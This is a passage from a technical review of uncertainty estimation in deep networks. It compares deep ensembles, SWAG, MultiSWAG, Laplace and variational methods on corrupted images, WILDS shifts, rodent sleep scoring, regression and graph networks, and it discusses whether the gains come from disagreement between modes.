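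The first inequality becomes an equality when $\pi=q$, and the second when $q$ puts all its probability on weights with the maximum likelihood. Both conditions hold when $\pi$ and $q$ are the same distribution, with equal spikes at $M$ such solutions. The likelihood is the same at every spike, so Bayes' rule leaves the learned prior $\pi$ unchanged, and the ensemble is the exact posterior under that prior.

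The proof is correct, but it gives little reason to prefer an ensemble. A single spike at one maximum-likelihood solution also meets both conditions, so the ordinary point estimate is just as Bayesian in this sense. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not identify which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty, and that using such a prior arguably makes the inference trivial. The theorem also assumes that the likelihood has a maximum, but there is none for a classifier that makes no training errors and has unbounded weights. They note that Wild and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion by keeping the prior fixed, finding that ensembles are Bayesian only if the members train jointly with a term that encourages diversity.

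### Models too large to train many times

Training a large language model from several random starts is usually too expensive, so researchers keep one pretrained model and represent uncertainty in a small part of it. A low-rank adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices. An ensemble trains several such adapters for the same $W$:

$$W_m=W+B_mA_m,\qquad m=1,\dots,M .$$

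If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent of that number, so five adapters need little extra storage. Prediction still takes a separate pass through the model for each adapter. The ensemble members share the pretrained weights, so they may differ much less than networks trained from scratch.

A Laplace approximation can instead place a Gaussian over the weights of one adapter. This needs only one fine-tuning run but describes only one mode. Fitting a Gaussian to each of several adapters gives a mixture. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are not unique, since replacing them with $R^{-1}A$ and $BR$ leaves their product unchanged for any invertible $R$. For ranks above 1, an adapter's posterior therefore has flat ridges even under a Gaussian prior, which violates the condition of sharp curvature in every direction.

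The router in a mixture-of-experts model is another small component for which several modes could be represented. Many layers of such a model contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token of text. The router multiplies the token's internal vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, applies the softmax to get probabilities, and keeps the highest few. If it keeps two experts and the second and third have probabilities of 0.21 and 0.20, a slight change in the input can send the token to a different expert, and the error can pass on to later layers.

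Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, replaces the router's fixed choice of experts with a probability distribution and leaves the experts unchanged. The thesis places the uncertainty in the router's weights (using dropout, SWAG or an ensemble of routers), in its scores, or in the final selection through a temperature that depends on the input. In tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, routing became more stable, and calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs improved. Only the ensemble of routers trains several separate solutions, and all of them choose among the same experts, so a distribution over routes won't show a mistake that every expert has learned.

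## How much do several modes help when inputs are noisy or unfamiliar?

Researchers train single networks and averages of networks on the same examples, then test them on changed inputs. In 2019, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran such tests on a small selection of popular methods. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as the inputs became less like the training data. Deep ensembles performed best and variational inference worst. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to newer methods, larger networks and input changes that occur in practice.

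### Corrupted photographs

Part of the 2023 work compared single and averaged networks, all with the same 20-layer design, on the same corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10-C. In the table, SWAG samples networks from a Gaussian around one solution, and MultiSWAG samples them from Gaussians around several. Severity 5 is the strongest corruption.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | NLL, clean | NLL, severity 5 | ECE, severity 5 |
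|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network (MAP) | 92.5% | 68.9% | 0.296 | 1.494 | 0.217 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 69.6% | 0.250 | 0.927 | 0.018 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 73.3% | 0.174 | 0.937 | 0.075 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0% | 72.8% | 0.258 | 0.841 | 0.082 |

The deep ensemble's accuracy lead over a single network grew from 1.9 points on clean images to 4.4 points at severity 5. Corruption lowered the single network's accuracy by 23.6 points, so averaging recovered less than a fifth of the loss. The predicted probabilities improved more, with negative log-likelihood falling by over a third. But SWAG achieved the same reduction around a single solution, and its calibration error was lower than the ensemble's. On these images, several modes were needed for the gain in accuracy but not for most of the gain in calibration.

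SWAG was well calibrated at severity 5 partly by luck. On clean images it was underconfident, with an accuracy 4.2 points above its mean confidence. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so by severity 5 this gap had nearly closed. The same thing happened to the underconfident image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest calibration error of all the methods on clean images, 0.008, but at severity 5 it was 6 points less accurate than the plain network.

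These scores average over all types of corruption, so they don't show how much averaging helps against noise alone. For Gaussian noise, the randomized-smoothing experiments described earlier are better evidence.

Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method's predictions with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of Izmailov and colleagues. SWAG and dropout, which are each built around one solution, came closer to those samples than the deep ensemble did on both clean and corrupted images. The ensemble was still more accurate than either. A method can therefore predict well under corruption without closely matching the best available estimate of the posterior. However, the Monte Carlo chains differ from one another, so they are an uncertain reference.

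### Changes that occur in practice

Artificial corruption may poorly represent the changes that occur when a network is in use, so the study also used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the test data come from different places, times or people than the training data. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predictions of that class that are right, and recall, the share of its true examples that the network identifies. Macro F1, shown in the table, averages these scores equally over all classes, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

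| Unfamiliar data | Score | One network | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs from new camera sites | Macro F1 | 0.280 | 0.312 | 0.337 |
| Satellite images from other years | Accuracy in the worst region | 31.0% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| Cell images from new experiments | Accuracy | 8.3% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| Satellite images used to estimate wealth | Worse of the urban and rural correlations | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
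| Online comments, toxic or not | Accuracy in the worst group | 42.0% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.3% |

Several modes clearly helped in the first three tasks, which were all image classification. In the second task, a single network had to choose among 62 kinds of building and land use. Its negative log-likelihood in the worst region was 5.44, worse than the $\log 62=4.13$ it would have scored by giving every class the same probability. The ensemble scored 3.45 but was still far too confident, with a mean confidence 27 points above its accuracy.

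For the wealth estimates, the differences in score are much smaller than the uncertainty in each score, about ±0.07. The ensemble's intervals were less overconfident than the single network's but still much too narrow.

Ensembling did not improve results on the two text tasks. The single comment classifier had only two classes but was right less than half the time in its worst group. So was the ensemble, apparently because its members made the same mistakes. Mean-field variational inference on the last layer did better with only one mode, reaching 53.7 per cent on the comments and 52.7 per cent on the reviews.

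Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members of a text ensemble end in the same mode because they all start from the same pretrained weights. This can't be the whole explanation, since the image classifiers in the first three tasks also shared pretrained weights and initially differed only in their new output layers. The text networks trained with a learning rate between a third and a tenth of the image classifiers', which may have kept them closer to their common start. The study used only one pretrained language model, DistilBERT, so the failure to reach different modes may also be specific to that design.

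Several networks can do worse than one if training leads them to poor solutions. Stein variational gradient descent, which makes its networks repel one another, scored 0.260 on the animal photographs, below the single network. The researchers think the repulsion drove the networks away from the good pretrained weights. The method was also less accurate than one network at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, at 66.6 per cent, but that explanation doesn't apply there because the networks weren't pretrained.

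Accuracy sometimes drops on unfamiliar data for a reason that averaging over weights would not fix. On Camelyon17, a seventh dataset the researchers tried, accuracy fell largely because batch normalization rescaled the new images with constants computed from the training images. Computing the constants from each batch of test images instead entirely closed the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

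### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

In October 2026, Sørensen and colleagues published a more detailed test, on networks that score sleep in rodents. A network receives two brain signals and one muscle signal and labels every four seconds as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training set held 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, and 36 recordings of other such mice served as familiar test data. The unfamiliar data came from five groups:

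- 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy
- 4 recordings of ordinary mice from a second laboratory
- 6 recordings of ordinary mice from a third laboratory
- 4 recordings of mutant mice from the second laboratory
- 8 recordings of rats from a fourth laboratory

Outside the narcolepsy group, the electrodes also differed. The second brain signal came from the surface of the brain, but in the training data it came from deeper tissue.

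The researchers compared the plain MAP network with nine approximations to the posterior. Six of these stay near one solution or follow one path from it: last-layer Laplace, SWA, SWAG, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and two variational methods. The other three, deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG, each combined ten separately trained solutions. The study used two network designs. U-Sleep is a convolutional network with 0.87 million weights, and CNN-GRU, with 1.27 million, adds a recurrent layer to carry information across time. The table shows selected results, with macro F1 in per cent and scores on unfamiliar inputs averaged over the five groups.

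| Network and method | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, unfamiliar | Log predictive density, familiar | Log predictive density, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, one network | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.186 | −0.481 |
| U-Sleep, SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | −0.138 | −0.376 |
| U-Sleep, SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | −0.152 | −0.362 |
| U-Sleep, deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | −0.142 | −0.299 |
| U-Sleep, MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | −0.133 | −0.311 |
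| CNN-GRU, one network | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.161 | −0.423 |
| CNN-GRU, SWAG | 91.8 | 78.8 | −0.137 | −0.361 |
| CNN-GRU, deep ensemble | 91.3 | 79.7 | −0.141 | −0.347 |
| CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 78.9 | −0.136 | −0.352 |

On familiar recordings, no method improved the F1 score by more than 2.2 points. On unfamiliar ones, MultiSWAG raised U-Sleep's score by 6.5 points, nearly half of the 13.7 points the single network had lost in moving from familiar to unfamiliar recordings. The ensemble raised the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct sleep stage from 0.62 to 0.74. Temperature scaling raised it only to 0.63 (a change in log predictive density from −0.481 to −0.460).

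CNN-GRU benefited much less. Its best F1 score on unfamiliar recordings was 79.7, which recovered about a fifth of the lost performance. Variational gradient descent, a single-mode method, came close with 79.2. It fits the centre of a Gaussian of fixed width and so favours flat regions of the loss function. With U-Sleep, however, it scored only 75.2, less than the plain network. MultiSWA also helped CNN-GRU little. Ten SWA solutions together scored 77.7, half a point more than one alone, whereas ten ordinary solutions gained 2.6 points over one.

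The study also shows how much a single network's performance can depend on the training run. The 95 per cent interval for the plain CNN-GRU's mean F1 score was ±0.2 points on familiar recordings and ±3.2 on unfamiliar ones. With five runs, these intervals imply standard deviations between runs of about 0.2 and 2.6 points. Networks that scored almost the same on familiar mice therefore differed widely on other animals, and this difference could not be seen in their familiar scores. Averaging ten networks protects a user from relying on a single bad one, even when the average gain is small.

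### Different uses of the uncertainty

A sleep laboratory could use the network's uncertainty to flag recordings unlike the training data, find stretches spoiled by artefacts, or predict where two human scorers will disagree. Sørensen and colleagues tested all three uses with total entropy as the score, and measured each by AUROC. They also tested selective prediction, in which the network rejects the windows with the most uncertain predictions and leaves them to a person. They measured this by the error rate among the windows kept, averaged over every possible share of windows kept, so lower is better. Each cell gives U-Sleep first and CNN-GRU second.

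| Use | One network | SWA | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar recordings (AUROC) | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.84 |
| Artefacts (AUROC) | 0.44, 0.54 | 0.49, 0.70 | 0.51, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.69 |
| Scorer disagreement (AUROC) | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.74 |
| Selective prediction (error rate) | 0.054, 0.055 | 0.049, 0.064 | 0.027, 0.036 | 0.026, 0.048 |

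SWA is a point estimate, since it predicts with only the mean of SWAG's Gaussian, yet it accounts for most of the improvement in detecting unfamiliar recordings. The best detector in the study was Spindle, an older and simpler sleep-scoring method from 2019 that combines a small convolutional network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. It reached 0.88. Its F1 score on unfamiliar recordings, 79.6, was within 0.1 points of the CNN-GRU ensemble's, but its log predictive density was far worse, at −0.676. For some purposes, then, a different single model can do as well as averaging over ten solutions.

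Selective prediction benefited more from several modes. The deep ensemble halved U-Sleep's average error rate among the windows it kept, from 5.4 to 2.7 per cent, while SWAG, which uses one mode, reduced it only to 4.1 per cent. Part of the ensemble's gain came from having fewer errors to reject, since it was 89.0 per cent accurate on unfamiliar recordings, compared with 84.6 per cent for the single network.

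No method systematically improved the detection of scorer disagreement, and every AUROC lay between 0.71 and 0.77. Scorers probably disagree mostly where the signal itself is ambiguous. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which a single network can already express. The U-Sleep ensemble's results fit this explanation, since its aleatoric term alone detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for its epistemic term. For the CNN-GRU ensemble, however, the aleatoric term reached 0.77, barely above the 0.76 for total entropy.

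The five unfamiliar groups contain only 50 recordings in total, and each group counts equally in the averages, so the four recordings of mutant mice count as much as the 28 of mice with narcolepsy. Laboratory, electrodes, species and scoring habits also changed together, so the study can't show which of these changes averaging protects against.

### Adding uncertainty around each mode

In the sleep study, MultiSWAG had the best average rank for log predictive density. Jordahn and colleagues tested whether adding a Gaussian around each mode helps. They trained every network 30 times from different starting points, on two sets of small photographs, one of film-review sentences and one of molecules. They then built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks, with and without local uncertainty. To add the local uncertainty, they used SWAG, last-layer Laplace or a more flexible refinement of Laplace.

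SWAG helped single networks on familiar data but hurt large ensembles. The effect reversed between five and ten members. Too few samples was not the cause, because drawing more from the Gaussians did not help. Equal weighting of the members was not the cause either, because weights fitted on held-out data came out almost exactly equal. Shrinking the Gaussians helped in nearly every case. The widths that suited single networks were too large for ensemble members.

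This follows from the way averaging affects confidence. Let $p_m(c)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$. The largest average probability can't exceed the average of the members' largest probabilities:

$$\max_c\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(c)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_c p_m(c).$$

An ensemble is at most as confident as its members are on average. If each member has an accuracy and a mean confidence of 90 per cent, and averaging raises accuracy to 92 per cent, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least 2 points. When the members are overconfident, averaging can instead bring confidence closer to accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, averaging the plain networks of Seligmann and colleagues lowered mean confidence from 97.0 to 94.1 per cent and raised accuracy from 92.5 to 94.4 per cent. The SWAG networks were already underconfident, and averaging widened the gap between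 confidence and accuracy from 4.2 to 9.9 points.

Networks become more overconfident on corrupted and unfamiliar data, so the extra caution of a method like MultiSWAG can help there. MultiSWAG did worse than the plain ensemble on clean images but had the best negative log-likelihood in the severity 5 results above. Jordahn and colleagues found a similar trade-off in detecting unfamiliar inputs, where local uncertainty gave ensembles of ten or more networks a very small advantage but worsened their predictions on familiar data. They measured only detection on the unfamiliar inputs, so their result doesn't conflict with the sleep study, which measured predictions. Someone who has the compute for ten networks and expects mostly familiar inputs has little reason to add the Gaussians.

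### Regression

Most of these tests involve classifiers, but Pasparakis and colleagues studied regression. Their networks use an image of a fibre-reinforced material to predict the stress at 16,384 points. They compared an ordinary network with three approximations to the posterior, each averaging 1,000 sampled networks.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| One network | 0.456 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.386 |
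| Mean-field variational inference | 0.404 |
| Dropout, best of 16 settings | 0.452 |

Monte Carlo sampling reduced the error by 15 per cent, but it took 66.5 hours of computation, compared with about 2 hours for each of the other methods. Mean-field inference, which fits a single Gaussian, achieved about three quarters of that reduction. The Monte Carlo sampler started at the trained network, with a prior centred on that network's weights and no initial period for moving away from them, so the experiment does not show that it reached another mode.

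The uncertainty maps differed more between methods than the errors did. Sampling and mean-field inference both gave the highest uncertainty where stress was high and where fibres met the surrounding material. Dropout gave its highest uncertainty elsewhere, and its average uncertainty varied almost ninefold across the 16 settings, depending on the dropout rate and which layers had dropout. Without a reference, a user could not tell which map to trust.

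The comparison used new images of the same kind as the training images, with no added noise. The paper repeats the three criticisms of point estimates, but this comparison shows only that averaging near one solution can reduce error on familiar inputs. The test may also have been easier than it looks. The 1,140 images came from 285 arrangements of fibres and their mirror images, four images for each arrangement. Unless the split kept each set of four together, some test images were reflections of training images.

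Seligmann and colleagues tested regression on unfamiliar inputs with two small datasets, one on house prices and one on the energy use of buildings. For each dataset, they used ordinary test sets and test sets whose inputs fell in a gap in the training data.

| Dataset and test inputs | Squared error, one network | Squared error, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, ordinary | 10.7 | 6.0 |
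| House prices, gap | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Energy use, ordinary | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| Energy use, gap | 34.4 | 31.4 |

Here averaging helped much more on ordinary inputs than in the gap, the reverse of the sleep study. The gap results for energy use vary so much between splits that the small improvement may be chance. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between networks, but in a gap the networks may all err in the same direction because their shared design leads them to fill it in similarly. In these experiments, averaging often helps more as inputs become less familiar, but not always.

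### How stable the rankings are

Variation between training runs limits how finely any such study can rank methods. For the plain U-Sleep network on unfamiliar recordings, the reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 F1 points between runs. Suppose two single-network methods both vary this much and one is truly better by 1 point. If a benchmark trains each method once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $3.5\sqrt2$, or about 5 points, and the worse method scores higher 42 per cent of the time. With five runs each, the worse method still has the higher average about a third of the time. Reducing that risk to 5 per cent would take almost 70 runs of each method.

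Sørensen and colleagues started SWA and SWAG from the same trained networks, which removes some of this noise and makes the comparison between them more trustworthy than the size of the intervals suggests. A gain of 6.5 points over the single network is also hard to attribute to chance, but the 0.4-point difference between MultiSWAG and the deep ensemble on the same recordings could easily be due to chance.

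Ensemble results look more stable than they are, because researchers reuse the same networks across ensembles. The sleep study drew its 100 ensembles of ten from one pool of 20 networks, enough for only two ensembles with no members in common. In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, any two ensembles of 20 drawn from 30 networks share at least ten members. On three of the WILDS image tasks, each ensemble used five of the same six networks, so any two shared four members. The variation between such ensembles understates how much the results would change with entirely new networks, a limitation that Sørensen and colleagues acknowledge.

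The best method can also depend on how the results are summarized. On unfamiliar sleep recordings, the deep ensemble had the best mean log predictive density for both network designs. MultiSWAG had a better average rank across the groups (4.7 against the ensemble's 6.2) because ranks don't reflect the size of each difference. With CNN-GRU, MultiSWA detected unfamiliar recordings better than the other new methods but was the worst of the three multimodal methods at scoring them.

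The 2023 study's animal-photograph results for several ensembles at familiar camera sites are probably wrong. The study lists a macro F1 score of 0.460 for one network at these sites and only 0.308 for the deep ensemble. But the deep ensemble's accuracy there, 75.2 per cent, is identical to its accuracy at the unfamiliar sites, and most of its other scores are nearly the same at both. Several other ensembles in the table show the same repetition. An ensemble of Laplace approximations, whose scores do not repeat, beats a single Laplace approximation by 0.489 to 0.456. The repeated results are therefore weak support for the paper's statement that ensembles were less accurate than single-mode methods at familiar sites.

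## Does the gain come from disagreement between modes?

Averaging separately trained networks usually improves predictions on noisy and unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement between the networks could help by cancelling errors, which would make the average more accurate on all kinds of input. It could also make the average less confident on inputs where the training data don't settle the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg say that methods that explore several modes give the strongest uncertainty estimates. A competing explanation is that an ensemble is just a more accurate predictor, and that an equally accurate single network would do as well on unfamiliar inputs.

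### What averaging guarantees

Let $M$ networks give the true answer the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$. The average NLL of the networks minus the NLL of their averaged prediction is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(-\log p_m)-(-\log\bar p)=\log\bar p-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_m\;\ge\;0.$$

The logarithm is concave, so the mean of the networks' log probabilities for the true answer never exceeds the log of their mean probability. The difference is called the Jensen gap. It is zero exactly when all the networks give the true answer the same probability, and when the probabilities differ only slightly it is about $\operatorname{Var}(p_m)/(2\bar p^2)$. Two networks that give the true answer probabilities of 0.88 and 0.92 have a gap of 0.00025 nats. The earlier networks A and B, which gave class 1 probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, have a gap of 0.85 nats if class 1 is true and about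 1.6 nats if class 0 is true.

For the Brier score, the gap equals the variance of the predictions. Write $p_m$ now for the whole vector of class probabilities and $\mathbf 1_y$ for the vector with a 1 at the true class. Expanding the square around $\bar p$ gives

$$\frac1M\sum_m\|p_m-\mathbf 1_y\|^2-\|\bar p-\mathbf 1_y\|^2=\frac1M\sum_m\|p_m-\bar p\|^2,$$

because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. The true class has dropped out of the right-hand side. For A and B the gain is 0.44 whichever class is true.

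An ensemble's advantage over its average member on these scores therefore always comes from disagreement, which is consistent with both accounts. But the inequality holds on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't compare the ensemble with its best member or with a larger network.

### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement reveals anything that the members' own uncertainty does not. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction by $U(p)=1-\sum_c p(c)^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. It splits in the same way as entropy:

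$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\|p_m-\bar p\|^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

For A and B the total is 0.50, of which 0.06 is the members' own uncertainty and 0.44 is disagreement.

They trained ensembles of five networks, using ten designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The unfamiliar test sets contained newly collected photographs of the same classes, photographs from another source, and corrupted images. As earlier work had found, the networks disagreed more on the unfamiliar images. But among images with the same uncertainty, averaged over the individual networks, disagreement was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The extra disagreement on unfamiliar images came with extra uncertainty in each network, which could have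 been measured from a single network.

This result doesn't follow from the algebra alone, since A and B are each nearly certain and still disagree. In a separate demonstration, Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference does give more variance on unfamiliar inputs, even when the noise is equal. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against deep ensembles as an approximation to the posterior than against averaging over the posterior itself.

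All of these unfamiliar images belonged to classes that the networks had learned. Fort and Laurent measured large divergences on images of house numbers, which were outside those classes, but neither study compared the divergences at equal member uncertainty. Disagreement could still carry extra information about images from classes the networks had not learned.

### One larger network

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network of a similar design that was four times as wide. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected photographs. For each image, they also measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs.

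Part of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same small network, and an image it got badly wrong leaves room for both the ensemble and the wide network to improve. The controls provide stronger evidence, since the ensemble's improvements resembled the wide network's about as closely as those of two equally accurate ensembles, or two single networks, resembled each other. Abe and colleagues interpret disagreement as an estimate of how much a prediction would improve with more capacity, since disagreement sets the size of an ensemble's gain.

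They then asked whether ensembles do better on unfamiliar inputs than their scores on familiar inputs predict. Earlier work had found that a network's accuracy on one test set closely predicts its accuracy on another. A model has "effective robustness" if it does better than that prediction. Abe and colleagues plotted error on familiar inputs against error on unfamiliar inputs for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, along with ensembles of four. The ensembles followed the same lines as the single networks, and the coefficients of the fitted lines differed by at most 1 per cent. Ensembles also had no clear advantage on NLL, the Brier score or one measure of calibration. Combining networks of different designs did not change this.

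Such a line can also explain why the ensemble's lead over a single network grew under corruption in Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results. If the line's slope is above 1, another single network with the ensemble's clean accuracy should see its lead over the original network grow by a similar amount.

Other results fit the rival account less well. In the sleep study, SWAG and the deep ensemble had the same F1 score on familiar recordings with U-Sleep, but the ensemble scored 2.9 points higher on unfamiliar ones. Variation between runs could explain part of that difference. In the randomized-smoothing experiments, an ensemble of three small networks beat a much larger single network, so extra capacity doesn't always replace an ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

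### Averages of overparameterised models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of this equivalence for random-feature models. Such a model resembles a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values:

$$h_D(x)=\frac{\theta_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\theta_D\phi_D(x)}{\sqrt D}.$$

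Each feature $\phi_i(x)$ is the output of one hidden unit, and training adjusts only the output weights $\theta_i$. When there are more features than training examples ($D>N$), many weight settings fit the data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the one with the smallest norm.

As $D$ grows, the prediction $h_D(x)$ approaches a fixed function $h_\infty(x)=k(x)^\top K^{-1}y$. The matrix $K$ contains the average product of features for each pair of training inputs, and the vector $k(x)$ contains the same average for $x$ paired with each training input. Dern and colleagues show that the average of $h_D$ over random features is also $h_\infty$, for any $D>N$. An infinite ensemble of finite models therefore makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a small weight-decay penalty, the two predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty.

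The equivalence changes the meaning of disagreement. Because the mean prediction is $h_\infty(x)$, the variance among members is

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(h_D(x)\bigr)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(h_D(x)-h_\infty(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

the expected squared change in the prediction if the model became infinitely wide. Averaging $M$ models divides this variance by $M$. Giving one model $M$ times as many features has about the same effect, so the two should have similar errors for the same number of parameters. In the paper's tests on California house prices, ensembles of small neural networks and larger single networks did perform alike at equal size.

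If the features are Gaussian, the variance is also proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure of ignorance. The formula is

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(h_D(x)\bigr)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1},$$

where $r^2(x)$ is the Gaussian process variance and $\|h_\infty\|$ is a measure of the size of the fitted function. With 100 examples, going from 201 to 1,101 features makes the variance ten times smaller, although the data are the same. Even in this favourable case, disagreement can rank inputs by ignorance but its absolute size depends on the width. For ReLU features the proportionality breaks down too, and the two kinds of variance had visibly different shapes in the experiments.

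The theorem can't settle the question for deep networks, because once its random features are fixed, the model has no separate basins and learns no new features. Networks that learn different features from different initializations might differ in ways that extra width would not reproduce.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

The theory implies that wide networks should disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows a similar effect by regrouping a fixed set of 24 image classifiers and treating each group's average prediction as one member. The variance between groups of $M$ networks is about $1/M$ of the variance between individual networks, so with two groups of twelve it is about a twelfth.

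Every grouping of the 24 networks gives the same average prediction and the same total entropy, but splits that entropy differently between the epistemic and aleatoric terms. Disagreement within a group moves to the aleatoric term, which is computed from the entropy of each group's average prediction. In Kirsch's experiment with CIFAR-10 networks, the epistemic term for images of house numbers shrank as the groups grew, and its AUROC for detecting those images slowly fell.

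Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, with its layers averaging over many internal parts. In ensembles of ten small digit classifiers, the epistemic term fell as the networks got wider, even on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Fellaji and Pennerath had reported this effect earlier in 2024. The smaller epistemic term didn't necessarily make detection worse, since the AUROC for recognising clothing rose slightly with width, but Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection deteriorated significantly on CIFAR-10.

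Kirsch looked for an ensemble hidden inside one wide digit classifier by learning ten masks, each of which kept a different part of its weights. The ten subnetworks recovered most of the epistemic term of a separately trained ensemble of the same width. This is only weak evidence that the wide network was already averaging over them, because the procedure rewarded the masks for being different. Kirsch also says that the result does not prove this explanation. When entropy was used as the score, the extracted ensemble was worse than the original network at detecting images of clothing as unfamiliar.

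### Graph networks that barely disagree

Even small networks in an ensemble can agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) examines message-passing networks, which work on linked data such as roads or molecules. In each layer, every node combines its own values with those of its neighbours. The researchers trained ensembles of five networks on eight datasets and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the NLL, and the constant guess is one fixed distribution fitted to the training labels.

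| Dataset | Type of answer | Constant guess | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Class | 1.792 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Cora | Class | 1.946 | 0.612 | 0.600 |
| Tolokers2 | Class | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.367 |
| MolHIV | Class | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Artnetviews | Number | 1.425 | 0.993 | 0.958 |
| Chameleon | Number | 1.415 | 0.868 | 0.749 |
| QM9, 5% sample | Number | 1.404 | 0.833 | 0.803 |
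| PEMS | Number | 1.37 | 2.51 | 2.39 |

The exponential of the drop in NLL is the factor by which the ensemble raises the typical probability of a test label. The increase was below 1 per cent on three of the classification datasets and about 1 per cent on Cora. Vieira and colleagues put the usual increase in computer vision at about 20 per cent. For regression ensembles, the increase was typically about 5 per cent. On Chameleon it was roughly 14 per cent, but with a wide confidence interval. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five.

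On PEMS, where the task is to fill in traffic speeds on a road network, the single network and the ensemble both predicted speeds more accurately than the constant guess, with a root-mean-square error of about 13.6 compared with 16.4. They still did worse overall because their predicted variances were much too small. Disagreement between the ensemble's members could have increased its variances, but the members hardly disagreed. In places, the ensemble's uncertainty was highest at roads whose speeds it had seen in training.

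A Bayesian graph network with a variational distribution around one solution scored 1.32, slightly better than the constant guess. A Gaussian process that treats speed as a smooth function on the road network scored 0.98. The Bayesian graph network was smaller and had its own prior, so the comparison is not exact, but here a single mode gave better uncertainty estimates than five separate training runs.

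### Where the small gains came from

For three of the regression datasets, Vieira and colleagues separated the effect of the ensemble's better predictions from that of its extra uncertainty. They kept the ensemble's mean prediction but replaced its total variance with the average of the members' own variances, which removes the disagreement term. On Artnetviews and QM9, the NLL stayed almost as good as the full ensemble's, so most of the improvement came from the averaged mean. The disagreement term mattered somewhat more on Chameleon. Ensembling increased calibration error on both QM9 and Chameleon, and on Chameleon it rose from 0.137 to 0.266.

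For the classifiers, the Jensen gap was close to zero, so the members gave the true labels almost the same probabilities. The best single run sometimes matched the ensemble, and the researchers suggest that choosing that run on validation data might keep most of the benefit with only one network.

The networks still agreed with one another when they made more mistakes. On two datasets, the researchers trained them on nodes in more loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested them on nodes in tightly connected ones. On Artnetviews, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3 per cent. On Tolokers2, the gain was below 1 per cent.

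The ensemble members had different weights, since averaging those weights into one network generally gave worse results than using a single member. But they computed almost the same function, so training from separate starting points had not added useful new modes.

### Why message passing limits disagreement

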